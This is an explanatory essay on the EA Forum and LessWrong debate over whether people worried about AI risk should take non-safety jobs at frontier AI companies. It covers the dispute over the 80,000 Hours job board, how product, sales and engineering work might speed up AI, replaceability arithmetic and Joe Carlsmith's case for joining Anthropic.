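# The case against taking non-safety jobs at safety-focused AI companies: the critics on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and the replies

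## Which jobs do the critics object to, and who are the critics?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of their employees believe that such models could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Since 2023, several writers who share that belief have argued that taking jobs at these companies makes a catastrophe more likely. They mostly criticize non-safety roles, whose main task is something other than reducing AI risk, such as product management, general engineering, sales and IT support. A few also object to safety research at the labs.

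The argument has taken place mostly within one community. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. The EA Forum is their main discussion site. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose users took up AI risk early, hosts much of the same debate and often the same posts. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit from the same movement, gives career advice and runs a job board of vacancies its staff think promising. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and Holly Elmore leads its US organisation.

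In June 2023, Benjamin Hilton collected reasons for people who fear AI to join the companies that build it, in a career review (a long advice article) for 80,000 Hours. A careful company at the front of the field could do safety research on models that outsiders cannot get, test for dangers and warn others, set standards for its rivals and lobby for sensible rules. Employees also gain career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that help them do more good later. Hilton thought this was probably the biggest effect of such a job for someone early in a career. A good employee might also become part of the organisation's "conscience", even if they were too junior to sway particular decisions.

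### The job board

Around May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety field, wrote privately to staff at 80,000 Hours about the jobs they were advertising as AI safety work. He published the email on 7 February 2024 in a comment beneath his EA Forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen 2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) He picked out four listings. Two were at OpenAI, for an IT support engineer to look after Mac computers, the local network and audiovisual equipment, and a full-stack software engineer to build and deploy AI products. The other two were at Anthropic, for a technical product manager to prototype new products, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document good practice on tasks that mattered to customers. The 80,000 Hours job board described its jobs as "handpicked"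 to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems.

Ellen objected both to the jobs and to the lack of any warning about what he saw as the two companies' record of racing and careless release. He thought the short company descriptions made both look more careful than they had been. He also asked how the charity weighed the good that a safety-minded recruit might do against how much the strong engineers it sent would help a company scale up its models. He guessed that more than half of the job board's readers knew little of this history, and by February 2024 he was treating that guess as a fact that the staff had failed to address. His complaint doesn't depend on the number, because a warning would not harm readers who already knew the history.

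The staff removed one of the four listings, for a full-stack engineer, because it looked more focused on capabilities work (making models more able or more useful) than the posting they had first seen. Little else had changed nine months later, according to Ellen, who still found product, prompt-engineering and IT support jobs on the board. Hilton replied on the day the email appeared. He disagreed that safety research at the labs did net harm, and wrote that the core reason for listing non-safety jobs was that working in a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

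Five days later Conor Barnes, who manages the board, added that the company descriptions had linked to Hilton's review since the previous June, until the links were accidentally dropped a few weeks earlier. He said the staff had now restored them and had also removed the prompt engineer and librarian job because it did not meet their standards. So Ellen was partly wrong about the missing warning, at least for the second half of 2023. But a link to a long article on the pros and cons is a weak warning, and in a follow-up email of 16 May 2023 Ellen had asked for something simpler, a cautionary line in the job description itself.

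The dispute intensified again after several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in spring 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it. It also emerged that the company had used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. On 3 July 2024 Raemon, a regular writer on both forums, posted *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024). Raemon wanted every OpenAI job removed, including safety jobs, but thought the case against listing Anthropic was less clear and that a prominent disclaimer might be enough for Anthropic and DeepMind. Raemon accepted that some people might still do useful work at OpenAI, but thought this would take unusual skill and knowledge of the company, and that a public job board is a poor way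 to find such people.

Barnes replied the same day and conceded a good deal. The staff had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first. About a month earlier, they had dropped the roles more loosely related to safety and kept only the information security and direct safety jobs, a small share of what the company advertised. Barnes defended listing the security jobs by arguing that it is better to prevent the theft of even a reckless company's models. On the rest of OpenAI, Barnes wrote that "we don't conceptualize the board as endorsing organisations".

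Readers of the thread did not think this was up to Barnes. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers, so many readers will take a listing as approval of the employer despite any disclaimers. He proposed splitting the board into one section for organisations the charity would endorse and another for everything else that might be useful. Another commenter, Elizabeth, doubted that the listing would reach the right people. She argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone who learned of its vacancies only from a charity's job board was unlikely to make it safer. She thought the listing was more likely to persuade a hesitant applicant to go ahead. She also thought that disclaimers could backfire, because readers would assume that a job must be very good if the charity listed it anyway.

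Nobody in the thread had data on how readers took the listings. Cotton-Barratt said he would be surprised, and would shift his view, if a survey found that under a tenth of readers saw an endorsement. Still, the critics' reading seems the natural one, given the word "handpicked" at the top of the page. Barnes partly accepted it, rewording the disclaimers on 5 July and promising to think about how to avoid implying approval. Raemon called the new wording an improvement but "pretty insufficient". Later that month Linda Linsefors, who works on building up the AI safety community, could not find the new wording on the page.

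By then the dispute was over which jobs count as safety, since Barnes had already stopped listing non-safety roles at OpenAI. Raemon put the chance at 60% that a job then being advertised, for an "Alignment Science" researcher, was really a capabilities job that involved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) in name only. Barnes relied on the company's descriptions of its teams, did not expect them to be "straightforward lies", and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon's argument is stronger. OpenAI had reportedly just broken a public promise of computing power to another safety team, superalignment, which it then dissolved, so its own descriptions of its safety teams were weak evidence. Barnes's publication test is more reliable, but the result would come too late for anyone who took the job in the meantime.

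### What 80,000 Hours advises

The charity's written advice was always more cautious than its listings. In a 2023 review, Hilton judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful". He told readers to avoid certain positions, including technical work on training very large models more efficiently, unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. He guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising jobs were also somewhat likely to do harm. But he thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm, and that the charity should sometimes recommend roles that might. He told Ellen that the job board listed only jobs consistent with the review. It is hard to see how product jobs at Anthropic met that standard unless the charity's staff felt "awesome" about Anthropic. Hilton did not claim this in the review, where he declined to say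 which labs people should work for.

Arden Koehler and colleagues began revising the review in May 2024 because the events of the past year had made them more worried about such jobs. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, presented the result on the EA Forum on 30 August. The overall verdict was still "it's complicated", but the list of doubtful jobs now covered most jobs at a company: research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, and also business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. Koehler writes that such jobs mainly make the company more successful and speed up AI, and advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership and structures. The new version also treats the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions as a possible bonus, no longer as a reason to join.

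80,000 Hours still gives this advice. As of September 2026, its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) kept the August 2024 text with small additions, and still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024". In a footnote, the charity discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

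If that tie ever softened the charity's view of Anthropic, it had stopped doing so by 2026. The job board has changed considerably since the review. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page on the board showed 38 open roles, all in safety, policy or security. That excludes jobs such as product manager and IT support engineer. Above the listings was a warning that the frontier companies were speeding towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our future". 80,000 Hours advised readers to take even a safety role only if they were confident of its impact compared with their other options, and had discussed their reasoning with other people. Ellen has largely got what he wanted on advertising non-safety jobs, though Barnes attributed the tighter OpenAI listings of 2024 to OpenAI's conduct, not to the complaints.

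The argument over endorsement continues. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had stated on its job board's explanatory page that a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation", which is plainer than Barnes's first answer to Raemon. It also disclosed there that, for familiar employers and types of role, its staff normally look at the details of a job for less than a minute. That may be enough to screen out a sales job, but not to tell real safety research from capabilities work with a safety title, which was Raemon's worry.

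Two further changes in 2026 are less directly relevant to the dispute. Barnes announced in July, in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The announcement did not change the rules on frontier companies, but experienced job seekers now see little on the board besides work related to AI and a few neighbouring risks. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) advises people already inside the companies, operations staff as well as researchers, on using their expertise and influence while they still have them.

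### How far each critic goes

The critics agree on less than the quarrel with 80,000 Hours might suggest.

| Critic | Safety research at a lab | Other jobs at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen (2024) | Harmful on balance | Harmful; career advisers should stop promoting them |
| Elmore | No meaningful path to safety impact | Opposed |
| Raemon (2024) | Perhaps, for a few people who know what they are walking into | Wary of all the labs, most of all OpenAI |
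| Mowshowitz (2024) | Reasonable, if the work really is safety work | No building of frontier capabilities at OpenAI or DeepMind; Anthropic possible on strict conditions |

Ellen's post was aimed at safety researchers, and the job listings came up only in the comments. Ellen argues that safety research cannot keep pace with the scaling of general-purpose models, that it helps companies sell their products, and that competition pulls researchers into other work. He also argues that the researchers' presence makes a company look safer than it is, which the critics call safety-washing. Cotton-Barratt objected that this would seem to make it better for labs to spend less on safety, and said he would want robust arguments for that claim. Ellen accepted much of the conclusion, saying he would rather the labs did not hire for safety roles that are close to ceremonial. But he allowed that having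 safety researchers inside might be good if employees blew the whistle on bad practice.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* disagreed, arguing that even capabilities jobs at the big labs are probably net positive, because an engineer worried about AI risk takes a job that an unworried one would otherwise fill.

Elmore objects that lab employees come under the company's influence and its non-disclosure agreements, and that so many effective altruists now work at Anthropic that the movement no longer examines the company properly. She applies this criticism to senior figures too. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a question-and-answer piece with her on LessWrong, recounts that when Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she responded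 with one word, "Sellout". Joe Rogero addresses ordinary job-seekers. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), he says that when they ask whether they should work at a frontier lab, his answer is always no.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave the most usable rule in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He said a person worried about extinction can reasonably take a safety job at a lab, after checking that the lab does legitimate safety work and that the job will not turn into capabilities work. But nobody with that worry should build frontier systems at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or be a good influence on the company. He called the contrary position "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger. Rob Wiblin, the host, replied that people whose judgement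 he trusts disagree widely on this, and that some of them think it insane to turn such a job down.

Mowshowitz made an exception for Anthropic, which seven OpenAI employees had left to found in 2021, partly over differences about safety. He thought one could reasonably consider a job there, provided the applicant talked to the people, judged what they were actually doing, spoke up once inside, and was willing to "walk out the door immediately" if asked to do something that was not good. He called himself a moderate because he knew reasonable people who would have nothing to do with any lab. His conditions depend on how Anthropic behaves at the time of the offer, so he might answer someone with an offer in late 2026 differently than he did in 2024.

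His rule also doesn't clearly cover the case Ellen's email began with. Mowshowitz was talking about the hundreds, or perhaps low thousands, of people who directly push the frontier forward. An IT support engineer or salesperson at OpenAI is not obviously one of them. To object to their jobs, a critic has to show that keeping the laptops running or signing up customers also brings dangerous AI closer.

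## How could a product, engineering or sales job speed up the AI race?

The critics think these jobs bring dangerous AI closer in three ways. Technical staff improve the models. Product and sales staff bring in revenue, which attracts investors and pays for computing power. And recruits who care about the dangers improve the company's reputation, which helps it hire more people and argue against regulation. In its review, 80,000 Hours accepts the first two, and describes as "very powerful" the argument that such work leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. Ellen has also argued for the third.

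Few jobs contribute equally by all three routes. A rough judgement of five of them:

| Job | Improves the models | Brings in money | Lends a good name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-training engineer | Directly | Better models sell | Yes, if known for worrying about AI risk |
| Product manager | A little, by finding where models fail users | Directly | Little |
| Salesperson | Hardly | Directly | Little |
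| Fundraiser or publicist | No | Possibly most per person | Directly |
| IT technician | By saving researchers' time | Hardly | Hardly |

### What Anthropic's founders did

Ellen made the most complete historical case in an essay published on 1 September 2025 about the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Ellen argues that they acted as "moderate accelerationists", who sped AI up while giving flawed reasons why this would make it safer.

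Much of the story comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. They persuaded him just enough for Microsoft to go ahead with a $1 billion investment, which came with a supercomputer of ten thousand Nvidia chips. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some of Amodei's colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but he insisted on using all ten thousand at once. The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic also published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed how performance improves with more data, compute and parameters. Ellen thinks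 the paper drew competitors' attention to the idea of scaling faster.

Technical work produced a demonstration that brought in money, which paid for the compute for a much stronger model. This is good evidence that the first two routes can work.

The part of the essay about Anthropic itself is weaker. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress. A month later TechCrunch reported on its pitch to investors, which promised a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and put the cost at a billion dollars over 18 months. Ellen then lists three releases:

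- In July 2023, a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that could take in 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, when ChatGPT's limit was 32,768.
- In March 2024, Claude Opus, which programmers came to prefer for large codebases.
- In October 2024, the first agent from a major lab that could operate a web browser, though it worked poorly.

He concedes that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. The pitch and the releases show Anthropic competing on capabilities, but they don't show how much that sped up the whole field.

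Ellen calls the essay a countercase and "not a balanced analysis". He tells people who joined Anthropic later that it is probably not about their work. The essay follows eight people, most of whom worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3 and went on to found, lead or advise a company. It shows little about ordinary hires, because very few of them will ever decide how to use ten thousand chips.

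An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that they thought many of the factual claims were wrong and Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but that they didn't have time to go through the details. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, wrote that the founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere, just as other OpenAI offshoots raised money from venture capitalists.

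That is a narrow form of the argument that someone else would soon have built the same thing. Ellen answers the broader form by pointing to Google. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but its executives declined to pool the company's compute for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. Google's hesitation is decent evidence that the timing was not fixed. It is much harder to argue that an engineer who joins in 2026 speeds up the race, because several companies are already scaling as fast as they can. Whether somebody else would do that engineer's job and whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it are separate questions.

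Ellen also disputes the hardware-overhang argument that slowing AI research only causes trouble later, because the world's stock of chips keeps growing and developers could then scale up very suddenly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in those years, has written that the effect seems real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighs all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower. Ellen replies that training bigger models makes companies order more chips, so chipmakers build more. One commenter granted that GPT-3 sped things up with no direct safety benefit, and that the boom had increased the supply of AI chips, but still expected earlier models to make the approach to the most dangerous ones more gradual. Ellen admitted that he didn't know how to model this soundly. Neither side has put numbers on the effect, so I would not let the overhang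 argument settle anybody's career choice. But Ellen's point about chip orders does mean we can't assume the chips would have piled up anyway.

### Engineers and the people who support them

Technical jobs differ widely in how much they speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that training larger models on more data and compute contributed most. It thought better algorithms and data might also contribute substantially, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications on them contributed less.

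The best collection of views on such work is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The charity asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take roles that advance capabilities, and published the 11 replies it received. One adviser was most wary of work that makes large models more efficient to train, through better model designs, training methods or hardware. The adviser would avoid this work, even if it would help their career, unless it clearly helped alignment or came with careful safeguards. Most academic machine learning research did not worry this adviser, because it has other aims.

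A second adviser estimated that one more engineer adds about a six-thousandth to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser thought the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field were likely to be much larger.

That comparison makes the share look too small, because most conference authors don't work on frontier models. Mowshowitz's estimate of hundreds or low thousands of people is a better base. If there are 1,000 of them and progress rises in proportion to their number, one more average engineer would bring the next year's progress forward by about nine hours, and one who is ten times as productive by three or four days. These figures are illustrations, and the true effect of an average recruit could be smaller if researchers are already waiting for compute.

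Another adviser stressed that AI talent is extremely concentrated, with top researchers and engineers single-handedly making large amounts of progress. If so, the strongest candidates, whom the labs most want to hire, have the most reason to hesitate.

One person's contribution to safety is usually small, so even a speed-up of a few hours could matter by comparison. But one adviser thought the benefits of an engineering job could easily outweigh the harm. Those benefits included career capital and helping an organisation do better safety research.

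An IT technician can speed up research indirectly. A technician who supports 100 researchers and saves each of them an hour a month frees 100 hours, which is more than half of one researcher's working month. But that figure assumes the job would otherwise go unfilled, when the company would hire someone else. The effect also depends on whom the technician supports. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job helping a safety team work with the rest of the company is often beneficial.

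### Safety work that also improves the product

People often can't tell capabilities work from safety work, though the critics' objection to capabilities work assumes they can. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published the technique in 2017. It is widely considered a way of aligning models, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

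On 31 August 2024, Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, commented on the EA Forum copy of the 80,000 Hours review. He thought people should ask how much work advances capabilities relative to safety, rather than whether it advances capabilities at all. A model that doesn't deceive its users is both safer and more useful to customers, and he thought it would be silly if the benefit to customers stopped everyone from working on deception. He struggled to think of any useful safety work that didn't advance capabilities at all.

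Yonatan Cale, another commenter, suggested keeping such results private, especially from the frontier labs. Nanda replied that safety research only matters if the labs use it, and that researchers learn from seeing their methods in real products. Nanda works at a lab, but he is right, because a safety method can't protect anyone if no developer knows about it.

A LessWrong commenter estimated, without a calculation, that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored the effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, one commenter gives an example of such a side effect, saying that experiments on training models to be aligned also teach companies how training works in general. Much like Nanda, this commenter concludes that people have to weigh the benefits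 against the side effects and accept some side effects.

Ellen sees little benefit to offset the harm, because he thinks safety research can't keep up with scaling. The other three reasons he gave in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* match the three routes. His evidence that competition pulls safety researchers into product work was a rumour, which he said he could not confirm, that Google managers had made DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing Google's Gemini model for launch. Similarly, 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other jobs.

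Nanda's test does little to justify a non-safety role. One of the anonymous advisers said that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but the reverse is rarely true, "and only accidentally so". A product engineer who makes Claude faster at writing code advances capabilities and may do nothing for safety, so the ratio of safety to capabilities progress is about as bad as it can be. The adviser who gave the conference figures would object that later safety insights may come from fields that look like capabilities today, such as security and robustness. That argument could justify taking some research jobs, but it hardly applies to sales.

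### What a sale pays for

Salespeople bring in revenue, which helps pay for the extra chips needed to train larger models. Better products also attract investment, which can pay for more fundamental research.

Investment in Anthropic soon exceeded the amount in the 2023 pitch. By the time of Ellen's essay, Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company, including $4 billion in November 2024. Investors who put in that much are betting largely on future sales, so staff who keep sales growing help bring in money from investors as well as customers.

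One person's part in this is still small. If a salesperson brings in $10 million a year that Anthropic would not otherwise have earned, that is one eight-hundredth of what Amazon invested. The real figure may be lower, because many customers would have bought from a colleague or signed up online. For the same reason, a company's revenue per employee can be far above what one more employee adds.

A sale most clearly speeds up AI when it brings in money that would otherwise have been spent outside the field. If a bank moves its contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, the field has no more money than before. 80,000 Hours notes that the companies compete for limited compute, talent and investment, so one company's gain may slow another down, although it may also provoke the other into racing harder.

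One of the anonymous advisers in the 80,000 Hours collection was fairly relaxed about junior technical jobs, because the skills a person gains probably do more good than the work does harm, but thought that raising funds for a lab or creating hype around its results was likely to be bad "unless you really back the lab". Such jobs are usually senior, have a large effect on capabilities and teach little that transfers to safety work. This seems right about fundraising, where one person can help to close a deal worth billions. Another adviser objected to anything that makes AI companies look very profitable, because it draws more companies into the field. That was a stronger reason to avoid publicity work in 2023 than it is now, since investors already know that AI companies can be valuable.

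### A good name

Ellen wrote in February 2024 that he would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. He wanted the labs to lose both the skills and the respectability that idealistic recruits bring.

Some evidence suggests that a reputation for caring about safety helps a company hire. A passage in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, a page on the technology writer Molly White's website, describes OpenAI as "bleeding huge amounts of talent to Anthropic in particular". It attributes Anthropic's appeal partly to the chance to build very powerful AI while being someone who cares about the dangers. Tallinn doubts that his money made much difference, but he thought it plausible, though he wasn't sure, that pointing to safety-minded investors had helped Anthropic attract its first recruits. Neither source measured the effect of reputation on hiring, and people also change jobs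 for pay, for colleagues or because they dislike their old employer.

It is less clear that an ordinary recruit adds to Anthropic's reputation, which rests mainly on its founders, published research and policies. A well-known hire such as Carlsmith may strengthen it, but an unknown account manager does not. Ellen replies that people should not treat this as an individual decision. He compares turning down these jobs to a protest, which works better when more people turn up, and wants the whole community to stop endorsing work at the labs. That is a reasonable argument about what career advisers and prominent researchers should say in public, and it explains why he cared so much about the job board. It gives a single applicant a weaker reason to refuse, unless others are refusing too.

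Ellen's main example on regulation is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Anthropic declined to support the first version. It asked legislators to drop pre-harm enforcement and rely on holding companies liable after harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in cautious support, but Newsom vetoed it. Ellen thinks the lobbying did real damage. Yet supporters of the bill saw Amodei's letter as one of the most significant developments in its favour, so the company's reputation probably gave it influence both when it sought changes and when it supported the bill. Executives and policy staff decided how to use that influence, with little involvement from Anthropic's salespeople and IT technicians.

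## Does refusing the job change anything if someone else takes it?

The most common reply to the critics is that the company will fill the post anyway. Under Raemon's post about OpenAI, one commenter argued that talented machine-learning researchers are so plentiful that removing the company's jobs from a charity's job board would hardly slow it down. The commenter expected OpenAI to hire someone just as able who, on average, cared less about safety, and suspected that the critics really objected to supporting a bad organisation, whatever the consequences.

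This is an argument from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the job about as well. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how far it goes. Let u be the chance that the post stays empty if an applicant turns it down. Let d be how much better she is at the job than her replacement, as a share of her own output. If she refuses, there is a chance of 1 − u that somebody else does the job, and that person does 1 − d of the harm she would have done. The share of the job's harm that she causes by accepting is the rest:

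1 − (1 − u)(1 − d) = u + (1 − u)d

If u and d are both 0.1, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so replaceability removes about four-fifths of the harm. It would remove all of the harm only if the company were certain to find someone equally good without delay. u can also stand for lost time. If people usually stay two years and a refusal delays the hire by ten weeks, about a tenth of the work goes undone.

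Raemon accepted much of this, and guessed in the same thread that one more person at OpenAI makes almost no difference but does slight harm on balance, because the company is good at hiring. If it picked you, you are probably a little better than the next candidate. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, likewise says of the big AI companies that "the marginal employee is somewhat worse". That supports a d above zero. But he says this while arguing that computing power has mattered more than staff for recent progress in algorithms. If so, there is less harm to share out among staff.

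The result varies a great deal with the job. The values below are invented.

| Case | u | d | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales post with many good applicants | 0.02 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Ordinary engineering post | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Post offered to an exceptional researcher | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Engineering post when many people refuse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |

The argument that someone else would take the job applies to a salesperson, but only weakly to an exceptional researcher. The total harm from one sales job is also probably small, so 7% of it is very little.

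Even a small share of the harm can be enough to make the job worse than the applicant's alternatives. Suppose an engineering job does 100 units of harm in total, 19 of which would happen only because she accepted. If she would do 25 units of good inside the company that her replacement would not, the job looks worthwhile. But if she could have done 10 units of good somewhere else, it doesn't, because the harm and the lost good add up to 29. The decision therefore depends on how the good she would do inside compares with the good she would give up outside, and people who say "someone else would take it" have usually estimated neither.

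Holly Elmore rejects this way of reasoning. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she calls it the "Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defence of just following orders. She argues that people say they had to do it because of what would have happened otherwise, and then construct that counterfactual however they like. She is right that an applicant with a generous offer is a poor judge of what would happen if they declined it. But the critics need a counterfactual too, because to argue that refusing a job would slow AI down, they have to say what the company would do next.

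### If many people refuse

Ellen also answers the replaceability argument with his call for the whole community to stop endorsing lab jobs. He expected that if career advisers said openly that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety, many people would realise that they might have to start restricting the work.

If many people refuse, both numbers in the formula rise. The company has to hire from further down its list, so the replacements get weaker, and it may eventually run out of acceptable candidates. If u rises to 0.5 and d to 0.2, each person who accepts causes 60% of the job's harm, about three times as much as before.

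The rise is unlikely to be smooth, though. Suppose a lab has 100 posts and 300 suitable people willing to take them. The first 200 refusals leave no post empty and only lower the quality of the staff. After that, each refusal leaves a post empty unless the company raises pay or lowers its hiring standards. A u of 0.5 therefore fits an applicant who thinks refusals are about as likely as not to have passed that point. Someone who refuses alone, well before that point, has little effect through u.

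One person's refusal may be linked to others' by example, since people notice what those they respect do. Refusals may also be linked because people with the same worries and the same evidence tend to reach the same decision, so that each in effect chooses for the group. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith considers a similar argument about the companies. On this argument, the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, so Anthropic should do what it wants every company to do, and stop. He thinks the argument fails because some of the other companies say they will continue regardless, so their choices don't depend on Anthropic's. The same objection applies to job applicants, since an engineer who doesn't fear AI isn't considering the same question as Ellen's readers and will take the job whatever they decide.

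Even Ellen's audience is divided. One commenter quoted survey figures showing that 13% of EA Forum users wanted AGI never to be built and 26% wanted some form of pause now. Another 21% wanted a pause only after a particular event or threshold, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. Most of them want some kind of restraint, but that doesn't mean they would agree to boycott an employer.

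A formal agreement would be a stronger link. Shapira suggested to Elmore that potential hires could set joint conditions for joining Anthropic, which he described as "almost like unionizing". One of his own conditions would be the right to say in a public profile that he works at Anthropic but that somebody should stop it. Elmore wished people did something like this, and suspected that the company already does some things to appease its staff. Nobody in the discussion mentioned an existing agreement of this kind.

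Collective refusal could therefore matter for jobs that draw on a small pool of people who worry about AI, most clearly alignment research at Anthropic and perhaps some senior technical posts. It could hardly matter for sales or IT support, where the company can recruit from the whole software industry. If every reader of the EA Forum turned down an account manager's job, u would barely change.

AI agents now do much of the engineering at the labs, which complicates the calculation further. In 2026, Redwood Research published an estimate that Anthropic's best internal models speed up its engineering more than OpenAI's do. A reader disputed this, having found OpenAI's public models better at difficult engineering. Whichever company is ahead, agents can do some of a missing employee's work. If they would do half the work of an empty post, the first term of the formula halves, and 19% becomes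 14%. But an engineer who directs dozens of agents well may get far more done than one who directs them badly. If that raised d from 0.1 to 0.3, the share would rise to 32%. My guess is that agents make refusal matter less for ordinary posts and more for the few people who decide what the agents work on, but I know of no measurement of either effect.

### If helping Anthropic is good

Everything so far takes it for granted that the job does harm. A stronger rebuttal denies this, at least for Anthropic. If the world is better off with a successful Anthropic in it, a person who helps the company succeed has nothing to excuse. (Replaceability then works against the applicant, because it shrinks the good she does by the same four-fifths.)

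Carlsmith made the fullest case for joining on 3 November 2025, when he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because there are valuable things that only frontier companies can do, or that they can do unusually well, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include:

- setting good norms for the industry;
- doing alignment research on the most advanced models and publishing it;
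- studying frightening behaviour in models and showing it to others;
- switching to large amounts of automated alignment research at the right moment;
- arguing for the right regulations and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time".

He judges that these outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without the company.

He qualifies nearly every step of his argument. He notes that the comparison might mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, and the company may already have absorbed too much of the safety community's talent. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it would cripple its business. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and says no company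 has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will build it anyway. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

He also doesn't think the decision depends on Anthropic being good. He knows people doing valuable safety work inside institutions he thinks are considerably worse. But he concedes the critics' basic point in a footnote, where he says that, to a first approximation, someone who joins an institution should expect to be a "multiplier" of whatever it is already doing. The direction of a person's own work can outweigh this, and has to be judged case by case.

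The footnote matters a great deal for non-safety roles. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out what character and values its model, Claude, should have, so his job has a specific aim beyond helping the company as a whole. A salesperson helps with whatever the company does, and the case for her job rests almost entirely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Carlsmith is "less sure than I'd like to be" about that, so the half or so of his argument that applies to her is the half he trusts less. She also strengthens the commercial side of the company, and he fears that commercial pressure will stop Anthropic from acting well when it is expensive.

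One EA Forum commenter called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that somehow reached the opposite conclusion, and thought he would do more good lobbying for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. By one count, the first comment had 16 votes disagreeing and 3 agreeing, while Carlsmith's post had 6 disagreeing and 3 agreeing, so the accusation of bad faith was even less popular than the decision. Carlsmith discusses working for restraint from outside the companies, but argues that people should also work on making AI safe, and that some of what labs are well placed to do, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger, helps bring about restraint. He declines to set out his own alternatives, and by the arithmetic above those could decide the matter.

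A commenter on LessWrong asked why Carlsmith would take shares in Anthropic when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to take the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family, but to keep the question open.

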